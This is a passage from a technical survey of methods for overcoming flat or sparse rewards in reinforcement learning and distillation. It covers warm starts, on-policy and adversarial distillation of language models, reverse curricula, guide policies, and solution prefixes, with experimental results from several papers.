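| Success rate of the reference model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
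| One in a thousand | 0.7% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| One in ten | 45% | 99.96% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a learner that starts at one success in a million would stop improving at a success rate of about 2%, even with perfect training. A better clone raises both this ceiling and the initial gradient. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 raises only the ceiling, because the initial gradient of the expected reward is still about one in a million. The penalty adds nothing to the initial gradient, because its own gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference model.

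*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests such a penalty on its own. The researchers took a small mathematics model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to minimise its KL divergence from its version from before that training. Its performance fell back almost exactly to the earlier level. When rewards are flat on most prompts, the penalty pulls the learner back toward the reference model on those prompts in the same way.

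If the reward still varies between attempts but performance has stopped rising, the anchor is a likely cause. Lowering $\beta$ or replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the learner will test this.

A warm start also doesn't help if the reward is flat even near the demonstrations, as it often was for Petrazzini and Antonelo's simulated cars.

### A short supervised phase for language models

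In 2023, Razin and colleagues tested warm starts on GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. Of their seven datasets, they used the three with the most flat prompts: NarrativeQA (questions about a text), ToTTo (descriptions of tables) and CommonGen.

Reinforcement learning changed the mean reward less on prompts that started with little reward spread. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its mean reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. On a dataset of film reviews, where few prompts had both little reward spread and a low mean reward, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

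They then compared a supervised phase with two common ways to make a model's answers more varied. One raises the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, and the other adds a bonus for randomness. The table shows the setting with the highest training reward for each.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
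| Higher temperature | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Randomness bonus | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| Supervised phase, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 | 0.544 |

More randomness doesn't help much because a language model has so many possible answers that spreading probability over all of them adds very little to each of the few good ones.

The supervised phase also teaches the task, so these scores alone don't show that it works by restoring the gradient. Results from a smaller supervised phase are better evidence. With 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training steps, later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. Even this partial phase considerably reduced the number of prompts for which the model's outputs earned nearly equal rewards. So few labels probably can't teach the model much about the texts, but they can teach it to answer the question instead of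 continuing the passage. Reinforcement learning also increased the reward roughly 5 to 18 times more after a supervised phase than without one.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained small classifiers to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among the earlier ones, so every likely label earned −1. The researchers computed the exact gradient by checking all the labels, so the classifiers didn't have to find the rewarded label by chance. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

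### On-policy distillation

In distillation, the demonstrator is another language model, called the teacher. On-policy distillation has the learner write an answer and the teacher score every token of it. If $s_t$ is the text so far and $y_t$ the next token, the usual reward is

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This is the log ratio from coupled estimation, but it can be computed directly instead of estimated, because both models output their probabilities. It also gives the learner a signal at every token, whereas a right-or-wrong grade gives only one per answer.

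A dense signal can still be wrong. The teacher's probabilities are most reliable after text that the teacher might have written, and a long answer by the learner may drift far from that. Li and colleagues measured this by having the teacher take over at different points in learner answers of over 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the learner's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was 2 points. Some decline is inevitable, because a late takeover leaves less of the answer to change.

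The limit on answer length also affected training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token run, the learner's next-token choices became erratic first at the ends of answers and then progressively earlier.

Overlap here means the share of the learner's most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's. In a successful run, it rose from 72% to 91%. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on all the learner's most likely tokens.

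The same learner didn't improve with a different teacher, although this teacher was slightly stronger at mathematics. It scored a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher, yet the gradient stayed small. Li and colleagues suggest that large rewards at different tokens pushed the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, rewards can vary widely and still produce almost no usable gradient.

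They also tested a warm start, which papers on language models confusingly call a "cold start". The learner was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been trained to continue text. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 200,000 answers to mathematics questions. One copy of the learner cloned these answers before on-policy distillation, while another skipped the cloning. Both used the same teacher and prompts for distillation.

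The cloned learner began with much higher overlap than the other and trained smoothly, while the other was unstable before it gradually recovered. The cloned learner was also more accurate throughout training. However, it had seen 200,000 extra teacher answers. The experiment shows that cloning followed by distillation works better than distillation alone, but it can't separate the benefit of higher overlap from that of more data.

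### Stored answers and fresh ones

In on-policy training, the learner normally writes new answers after every update. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is worthwhile in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* In their alternative, the initial learner writes one set of answers, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses that set. The learner's probabilities still change, so the log ratio stays up to date.

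The comparison of the two methods covered 17 pairs of learner and teacher, measured by accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Stored answers did better over the course of training in 14 pairs, although in two of these the average difference was under 0.25 points. The table shows some of the pairs, with overlap measured on the 64 most likely tokens.

| Learner | Teacher | Initial overlap | Final gain from stored answers (points) |
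|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics expert | 89.3% | −0.1 |

The correlation between overlap and the average gain was −0.73. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between model families, because every pair below 69% overlap has a Qwen3 learner and no pair above 70% does. The paper's largest reported gain, 13.6 points, is for the first pair in the table and compares stored answers with another paper's on-policy result, which used a 16,000-token limit. When both methods had a 4,000-token limit, the gain was 9.5 points.

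When the learner and teacher overlap little, the learner's new answers tend to grow longer and drift away from text the teacher is likely to produce. Stored answers can't drift this way, but they have to be the learner's own, because replacing them with the teacher's gave worse results.

Zhao and colleagues found that a warm start helped little. In two pairs, one round of cloning on teacher answers raised the overlap by less than a percentage point, and later training on stored answers ended up worse than without the cloning. On low-overlap pairs, on-policy distillation reached about the same final accuracy whatever checkpoint it started from.

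Li and colleagues did find a benefit, but their learner was a base model, while most of the others had already been through instruction tuning, which normally includes a supervised phase. When Zhao and colleagues tried a base model, its initial answers were so weak that stored answers did worse than fresh ones. Both results fit the view that the first supervised phase matters much more than a second one.

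### Whether a supervised phase is necessary

Fan argues that theory makes a supervised phase necessary for on-policy distillation. The argument treats the best policy under the KL penalty as a target distribution. To train towards it with samples from another distribution, each sample needs a weight $w$ proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities. The effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2},$$

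is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. It collapses when few samples fall where the target has most of its probability.

Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 answers, one of them is correct, and $\beta = 0.1$. The correct answer gets a weight of about 22,000 and the others get 1, so the effective sample size is 1.1. If none is correct, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the batch contains no information about success.

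The calculation shows that training requires overlap, but a supervised phase is only one way to get it. The calculation also assumes that the learner tries to reach the final target using samples from a fixed distribution. An on-policy learner can instead take a small step, sample again and find more successes. Ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't need these weights, because the learner trains on its own text with the log ratio as the reward. That reward can still vary between samples when the two models are far apart.

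Fan's main experiment on this point doesn't test a supervised phase either, because both conditions use the same warm-started four-billion-parameter model and differ only in how it writes answers. With long reasoning on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.6% of answers had a readable result, and 99.2% of groups had equal rewards. With reasoning off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, 84.6% of answers had a readable result, and the share of groups with equal rewards fell to 60.2%. The first limit probably cut the answers off before they finished. The experiment is a good example of a lost signal with an easy fix, but it provides little evidence about cloning.

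Another experiment in the paper better supports the role of overlap. Over three runs, PPO and GRPO produced almost identical update directions when sampling stayed close to the reference model. When sampling was not kept close to it, the cosine similarity between their updates fell to 0.11–0.36.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a supervised phase first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Fan notes that its answers had severe style and safety problems compared with those of DeepSeek-R1, which had a small supervised phase. Those problems are good reasons to include a supervised phase, but they don't show that learning is impossible without one. Li and colleagues also trained one of their own teachers by applying GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, and it performed about as well on mathematics benchmarks as the standard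 Qwen3-4B without its reasoning mode.

These base models have already learned to predict huge amounts of text, including worked mathematics, which is itself a form of cloning. As a result, some of their first attempts are correct. A prompt can increase that share without further training, as worked examples did for Hou's small model. A robot arm that starts with random movements has had no comparable training, so a supervised phase is much harder to replace in robotics.

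### Adversarial training on text

A discriminator can also provide the reward when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with commercial models that return only text. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the discriminator's gradient can't pass through the learner's output, so the learner is trained by policy gradient with the discriminator's score as the reward. SeqGAN (2017) was an early system of this kind, and its generator was first trained by cloning on the training text, before adversarial training began.

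*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach in generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator sees a teacher's answer and a learner's answer to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher. The reward is the raw score, with no squashing function to flatten it. In the first of three passes through the data, the learner clones the teacher's answers while the discriminator trains on the same prompts. The other two passes are adversarial.

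They removed each part of the warm-up separately for a seven-billion-parameter learner with GPT-5-Chat as its teacher. Another model graded the answers.

| Version | Chat test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Cloning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the learner's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

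Skipping the learner's warm-up lowered the scores, though they stayed above those of cloning alone. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to a discriminator that can easily tell the two models apart early on. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up instead lowered them more, to below those of cloning. The differences are small, and the researchers chose each run's checkpoint partly by its score from the same grader, so the exact order is uncertain.

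In another experiment, the discriminator was trained against the cloned learner and then frozen. After about 300 steps, the learner was exploiting it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training the discriminator before updating the policy therefore helps only if the discriminator also keeps training afterwards.

Later work has kept the warm-up. *SODA* (2026) lists it as a requirement of GAD, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) uses one pass of it for both models. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues prove that the ideal discriminator score for an answer is the log ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the distribution of answers the discriminator trains against, plus a constant for each prompt. If those answers all come from the latest learner, the reward shifts after every update, so they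 fill half of each discriminator batch with answers from earlier versions of the learner. This raised scores by 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD's approach, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) starts adversarial training without first cloning the demonstrations. Its method, RARO, uses one language model both to write answers and to act as the critic, a discriminator that reasons in words. The critic compares the learner's answer with the demonstrator's and either picks one as the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

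The table compares RARO with supervised training on the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning that uses an answer checker. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Each column covers one model size, and all methods start from instruction-tuned models.

| Method | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | Mathematics accuracy (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the demonstrator's (7 billion) |
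|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised training | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with answer checking | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

With a success rate of 2%, about one in seven groups of eight attempts would still contain a correct answer if every question were equally hard. Even so, RARO's reward would be flat if the critic always recognised the demonstrator's answer. The tie option probably helps prevent this, and sharing weights may help too, because the critic then starts with the same abilities as the learner. On mathematics with a smaller model, removing the tie option reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and using separate models reduced it to 39.4%.

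A discriminator can identify a learner's answer by its wording even when the content is good. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a discriminator that treats all demonstrations as good and all the learner's attempts as bad tends to learn style instead of quality of reasoning. The paper's method counts an attempt as good if its final answer agrees with the demonstration, and it adds demonstrations with deliberate errors as bad examples. Cloning also reduces the problem, by making the learner's style more like the demonstrator's before the discriminator starts to judge it.

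When answers can be checked, a correctness reward can provide a learning signal while the discriminator is too confident to provide one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines this reward with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations to capture qualities that the correctness check misses. The correctness reward helps an untrained learner only if some of its first answers are correct.

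## Curricula that start near the demonstrator's states

If a learner rarely reaches the states where its reward varies, training episodes can begin in those states. This changes where each episode starts but leaves the policy and the reward as they are. Most methods move the start back to the ordinary one as training goes on. Starting episodes from demonstration states also lowers the mismatch coefficient.

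### Ten steps with one right sequence

Suppose a task has ten steps with four possible actions each, and only one sequence of ten actions earns a reward. A learner that acts at random needs about a million ($4^{10}$) episodes on average to find it. If a demonstration recorded the states along the way, training can start in the last of them, one step from the goal, and the learner succeeds after four episodes on average. Once it has mastered that step, training starts two steps from the goal, where only one step is new. Finding all ten actions this way takes 40 episodes on average.

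Starting one step from an unknown action also makes each update more informative. At a success rate of one in four, 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with about one group in 131,000 from the ordinary start.

Having these starts available matters more than their order. If every episode begins at a random position along the demonstration, and one success is enough for the learner to master every step in that episode, the learner needs about 245 episodes. Moving the start back in larger jumps also takes more episodes, with a total of 80 for jumps of two steps and about 2,000 for jumps of five.

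The idea dates back to at least the 1990s. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) names "learning from easy missions" by Asada and colleagues as one of the earliest examples. Their learner started close to the goal and then progressively further away.

### Random points of a recorded motion

*DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated bodies to copy short recorded motions, such as walks and backflips. Its tracking reward is almost flat when the error is large, so a policy early in training that always starts from the first frame gets little guidance on later frames.

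In a backflip, jumping earns less reward than staying upright until the learner can land, so training discourages the jump. DeepMimic therefore starts each episode at a random moment of the recording, with the body matching the recorded pose and speed. Some episodes begin in mid-air, so the learner can practise landing before it can jump. DeepMimic also ends an episode early if the torso or head touches the ground, and the learner earns zero reward for the remaining time.

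The table gives the return after training as a share of the maximum. All tests began from a fixed start and ran to full length, even after a fall.

| Motion | Random starts and early termination | Early termination only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spin kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These returns suggest that early termination matters far more than random starts, but they understate the effect of random starts on the backflip. Without early termination, learners could fall over and mime the motion on the ground. Without random starts, the backflip learner never turned over in the air, yet it still earned 0.73 for a small backward hop. Most of these results come from a single training run, although the paper reports consistent behaviour across several.

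*DiffMimic* (2023) later added random starts to a method that computes gradients through a differentiable physics simulator. The number of samples needed fell from 14.9 million to 3.8 million for a backflip and from 7.9 million to 1.6 million for a walk. Training with random starts alone did not converge in that setting, even with early termination, so the gain depended on the rest of the method.

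Random starts require good recordings and a simulator that can place the body in any recorded state. *SFV* (2018) reconstructs motions from video, and errors in the reconstruction can produce poses that the body first has to recover from. It therefore learns a distribution of start states that helps training, instead of taking them straight from the recording. In *DeVI* (2026), a simulated person learns to handle objects from generated videos. These videos don't give the object's full position and orientation, so most moments are hard to use as starts. *DeVI* concentrates its trials near the moment the person first interacts with the object, which worked better than always starting from the first frame.

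### Moving the start back from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, do without demonstrations. Their method needs one state in which the task is complete and grows the set of start states outwards from it:

1. Place the learner in the goal state and take up to 50 random actions. Every state on the way is a possible start, and all of them are physically feasible.
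2. Train the policy from a sample of these states.
3. Keep the states from which it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. Take random actions from those states to find new ones, add some older starts so that the learner doesn't forget them, and train again.

They tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to fit a ring over a peg or turn a key in a lock. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and the test starts covered all feasible positions within 40 centimetres of the target. Ordinary training from the same spread of starts reached about 10% success on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and succeeded only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. The reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Adding a reward based on distance to the goal did not help with the ring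 task and made performance on the key task considerably worse.

Random actions must be able to lead away from the goal and back. This holds when the goal is a ring on a peg, but not when it is a broken cup. The set of starts also grows in every direction, so it includes many starts that no sensible route to the goal would use.

*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) starts each episode at a random point within a short stretch of one demonstration, and moves that stretch from the end of the demonstration to its beginning as training proceeds. The demonstration doesn't have to include actions or be optimal, because the learner trains on the task's own reward.

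For a simplified navigation problem, Resnick and colleagues derive how the cost depends on the path length $M$, the number of steps $m$ by which the start moves back each time, and the probability $\alpha$ that a random step leads towards the goal:

$$\text{ordinary start: at least of order } M\alpha^{-M/2}, \qquad \text{Backplay: at most of order } \frac{M^2}{m}\,\alpha^{-m}.$$

Ordinary training takes time exponential in the length of the path, while Backplay takes time exponential only in the size of its jumps. Training from random starting points along the whole demonstration takes about $M$ times as long as Backplay.

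This may explain why the order of starts mattered in only one of the two Backplay experiments. The first used 100 mazes with demonstrations of at least 35 steps. After 2,000 rounds of training, the learner found a path at most five steps longer than the shortest in every maze with Backplay, in 91% with random starts, in 51% with Florensa and colleagues' method and in none with ordinary starts. When the demonstrations were ten steps longer than the shortest path, the learner trained with Backplay found the shortest path in 54% of the mazes, so it could improve on its demonstrator.

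The other experiment used Pommerman, a four-player bomb game that lasts up to 800 steps and rewards only the final result. The agent trained with Backplay learned to beat the program that had provided the demonstrations, while agents trained from random or ordinary starts learned almost nothing. After training on 100 boards, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new boards. Four equally good players would each win about a quarter of the games.

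A poor demonstration can still slow learning. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstrator takes a long route and a shortcut begins near the ordinary start. Backplay spends most of its early training on the long route, so they expect ordinary training to find the shortcut sooner.

### A guide that acts first

Physical robots usually can't start in the middle of a task. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reaches intermediate states by letting an existing policy, the guide, act first. The guide controls the robot for $h$ steps, then the learner takes over until the end of the episode. At first the guide controls nearly the whole episode. Whenever the combined performance passes a threshold, $h$ shrinks, until the learner acts alone.

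The main experiments combine this with QT-Opt, a method that learns the value of actions from camera images. A simulated arm had to grasp any object in one task and a particular object in the other. The guide was a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. When QT-Opt was run on its own, it also had the demonstrations in its memory. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Demonstrations | Guide alone | QT-Opt alone | With guide, $h$ shrinking | With guide, random $h$ |
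|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Any object | 200 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One object | 20 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| One object | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

A guide that succeeds only one time in five was therefore enough to start the learning. With 200 demonstrations, the easier task no longer needed a guide. Choosing $h$ at random for each episode slowed learning at first but worked about as well in the end. This is consistent with the small difference between ordered and random starts in the ten-step example.

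The order mattered more when a simulated four-legged robot crossed a large maze. With 100,000 recorded steps to learn from, the scores were 3 without a guide, 18 with a random $h$ and 36 with a shrinking one. With a million steps, the guide made no difference, and with 10,000, every version scored almost zero. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the guide lowered the score from 50 to 29 on the full dataset.

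In theory, the guide must visit the states that an optimal policy visits, but it may take the wrong actions there. If it visits those states, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that a motionless guide would leave the learner worse off than it would be with random exploration until the curriculum ends.

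*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two ways of choosing $h$ by drawing it at random between zero and a maximum, and lowering the maximum each time average performance passes a threshold. The learner therefore practises some nearly unaided episodes from the start of training.

### Resets when the reward is also learned

The learners in the mazes and grasping tasks had a fixed reward for success. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward changes during training. The algorithm alternates between finding a reward under which the demonstrator scores higher than the learner and training the learner on that reward. GAIL does this in small steps. Each time the reward changes, the learner may have to search again.

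Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can take on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. For the ten-step example, this is again about a million. If episodes start in states from the demonstrations, a polynomial number of interactions is enough for each round of training.

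But a learner that trains only from the demonstrator's states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. With an average training error of $\bar\epsilon$, its shortfall can reach the order of $\bar\epsilon\,T^2$, the same quadratic growth as in the classic bound for cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which mixes demonstrated starts with ordinary ones.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods that avoid resetting the real environment to demonstrated states. HyPE starts every episode at the ordinary start but trains the policy and its value function on a mixture of the demonstrator's steps and the learner's own. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and starts practice episodes in demonstrated states inside that model, which is possible because the model is a program that can start in any state.

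They tested both on a four-legged robot in a large maze, using only the learned reward. FILTER scored zero, as did the other baselines that interact with the environment, so demonstrated starts alone weren't enough. HyPE learned something but did worse than cloning. HyPE with real resets did better than cloning, and so did HyPER, which needed no real resets and fewer interactions. HyPER moved its starts backwards along the demonstrations during training, as Backplay does.

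Ren and colleagues conclude that demonstrated actions are important in such tasks. HyPE and HyPER train on those actions, while FILTER uses only the demonstrated states. The researchers also note that FILTER's strongest earlier results on these mazes relied on the same mixed training. On simulated walking and running bodies, HyPE and HyPER learned faster than FILTER, and their advantage grew on harder tasks.

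### Part of the solution in the prompt

A language model can start in the middle of a solution if the prompt includes the first part. The model writes the rest, and an answer checker grades the result. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the backward curriculum this way. The method picks several points in a demonstrated solution, usually at line breaks, starts the model from the last one, and moves back until the model starts from the question alone.

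Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, propose PrefixRL for problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts:

1. Sample answers from the initial model until one is correct. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand samples.
2. Cut the correct answer at several points from which the model has a reasonable chance of finishing, and add each opening (the prefix) to a copy of the problem.
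3. Train on the problems with and without prefixes, using the same reward for both. The gradient covers only the tokens that the model writes itself.

In their examples, the success rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as the name of the right lemma, and then rose sharply. The demonstrator here is the learner itself on a rare successful attempt, so the solution lies within the learner's support.

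The comparison method used supervised training on the same correct answers, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the correct answers. Its final accuracy on the original training problems, without prefixes, was more than three times as high. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 12%. It also worked when a model from another family wrote the prefixes.

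Setlur and colleagues prove that including the prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the prefixes come from correct solutions and some policy within the model's capacity could write all of them. They also construct a worst case in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer for ordinary training, but polynomially for PrefixRL.

The gain carries over to problems without the prefix, even when training never includes them. Setlur and colleagues call this back-generalisation. It is possible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every step, so practising step ten can change its probabilities for step one, which would stay unchanged in a policy stored as a table. The model didn't simply learn to write the prefix. When a prefix contained a poor strategy, the model still abandoned that strategy faster under PrefixRL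 than under ordinary training.

There is also evidence that a prefix can help without containing a correct start. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a language model learned to continue openings written by smaller models. Another model judged most of the sampled openings unhelpful or wrong, yet the training consistently improved performance. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar openings pushing the model out of its usual lines of reasoning. If so, part of the benefit in other prefix experiments may come from variety rather than from starting closer to a solution. Comparing correct prefixes with equally unfamiliar wrong ones would separate the two effects.

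### How much of the solution to reveal

GRPO's update for a prompt is zero if the prefix is so short that every attempt fails or so long that every attempt succeeds. The update tends to be largest when about half the attempts succeed.

*From Data-Centric to Sample-Centric* (2025) reveals part of an expert solution only for problems that the model fails to solve without help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) keeps adjusting the length of the revealed prefix during training to hold a target success rate, because the length needed differs between problems and becomes shorter as the model improves. The paper measures progress on new problems without any prefix.

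The number of revealed tokens is a crude measure of how much a prefix helps the model. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which the model would write 190 with probability 0.95 each and ten key tokens with probability 0.1 each. If all ten are in the first half, revealing that half removes 84% of the solution's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) therefore sets the prefix by the share of surprisal left for the model. It learns which of a few levels to use from all questions together, because the results for any single question are too noisy to rank the levels.

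*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses the prefix only to generate attempts. The prompt includes part of a reference solution and an instruction to write a complete solution without copying it. The update then treats the answer as if the model had written it for the bare problem, so training and testing use the same prompt. This requires weighting each answer by its probability without the prefix divided by its probability with it. With exact weights, the average update equals the ordinary policy gradient for the bare problem, so it can still be tiny. But the batch contains successes, so the direction of the update is much less noisy. The weights are hard to use for long answers because each is a product of ratios over all the tokens.

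Without a reference solution, a model can branch from its own attempts. For hard problems, *ExTra* (2026) searches the intermediate steps of the model's attempts and selects the opening with the lowest average next-token uncertainty. Later batches continue from that opening, and only the new tokens contribute to the update. An opening can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. The method also rewards novel attempts, partly to avoid repeatedly returning to the same opening.

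### Blending learner and teacher

In on-policy distillation, a solution path that the learner almost never starts gets almost no training, however likely the teacher is to choose it. *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, the learner's next-token distribution diverged from the teacher's 1.5 to 2.4 times as much in states reached under the teacher's distribution as in states the learner reached alone.

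Their method samples answers from a blend of the two models. With $\pi_\theta$ for the learner and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the probability of the next token $v$ after the text $s$ is

$$q_\alpha(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(v \mid s)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi_T(v \mid s)^{\alpha}.$$

The blend is the learner at $\alpha = 0$ and the teacher at $\alpha = 1$. Chen and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.6$. Suppose the learner gives the right first token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 90%, while both put the rest on the same other token. The blend then produces the right token about 1.5% of the time.

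The learner proposes each token, and the method keeps it with probability $\min(1, q_\alpha/\pi_\theta)$. Otherwise it draws a replacement from the tokens that the blend favours more than the learner does. For three tokens:

| Token | Learner | Teacher | Blend | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Replaced in 41% of cases |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | Always kept |
| c | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Always kept; the usual replacement |

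This rule, which is also used in speculative decoding to speed up text generation, produces exactly the blended distribution while replacing as few of the learner's tokens as possible, here 24%. The training loss is the same as in ordinary on-policy distillation, but it is computed on states that the blend reached. Replacements become rarer without any schedule as the learner approaches the teacher. In one run, they fell from 6.9% to 4.9% of tokens over 80 updates.

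Chen and colleagues trained six small models on school competition problems and tested them, without the teacher's help, on five sets of mathematics questions. Their method raised average accuracy with one attempt by 0.9 to 2.0 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.2 to 3.4 points. They also doubled the length of ordinary training for one model, but this did not close the gap.

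Another experiment tested whether any disturbance of the learner's text would help. In a four-billion-parameter model, ordinary distillation reduced the divergence in teacher-reached states by 15.0% within 40 updates, and the blend reduced it by 21.7%. Random replacement tokens reduced it by 13.9%, and teacher tokens at random positions reduced it by 14.2%. The blend's advantage therefore depended on replacing tokens where the models disagreed. Unfamiliar text alone did not help in this setting, unlike in the weak-model experiment.

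More help from the teacher is not always better. With $\alpha = 1$, the same model scored slightly higher with one attempt (22.6% against 22.3%) but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts (52.2% against 54.9%).

The method needs the teacher's full next-token probabilities during generation, and both models must use the same tokenizer. The training answers had at most 320 tokens, so the experiments don't show whether the blend prevents the drift that Li, Zuo and colleagues found in learner answers of over 10,000 tokens.

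### Stages that advance too fast

The total of 40 episodes in the ten-step example holds only if the learner always repeats mastered steps correctly. If it repeats each mastered step correctly 90% of the time, the expected total rises to 67 episodes, and at 50% it rises to about 4,100. If the learner forgets everything between stages, the total is 1.4 million, more than it would need without a curriculum.

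Resnick and colleagues found that Backplay did badly when the starting point moved back too quickly, but did not fail when it moved too slowly. The success rate typically dropped after each move and then recovered. In a few runs it fell to zero when training reached the ordinary starting point, and the researchers could not explain why only some of these runs recovered. Waiting for a high success rate at every stage worked but took too long, so the learner doesn't need to perform perfectly at one stage before starting the next.

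Mixing in start states from earlier stages of the curriculum protects against forgetting. Florensa and colleagues draw 100 of every 300 start states this way. Starting at random points along the whole demonstration also protects against forgetting and needs no schedule, but the learner progresses more slowly on long tasks.

### Skills that hold only from helped starts

A learner can do well in training and still fail the real task. In the ten-step example with random starts, suppose the learner has mastered the last five steps but acts at random in the first five. It succeeds in 53% of training episodes but in only 0.1% of episodes from the ordinary start. Evaluations throughout training therefore have to begin from the ordinary start, without a guide or prefix.

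Including ordinary starts in training also helps, as FILTER and PrefixRL do. A language model trained without ordinary starts may finish a proof well when given the lemma but never produce the lemma itself.

Starting episodes near the demonstrator's states also distorts measurements of how much the learner's states overlap with the demonstrator's. The first steps after such a reset resemble the demonstrations whatever the learner does, so the learner looks closer to the demonstrator than it is. Measuring overlap in runs without these resets avoids this bias.

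## Demonstrations given by people

In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrator was a program with the same body as the learner, so the learner could in principle do everything the demonstrator did. A person usually has a different body, pauses to think and provides only a few recordings. A learner can therefore fail to imitate a person for reasons other than a vanishing gradient.
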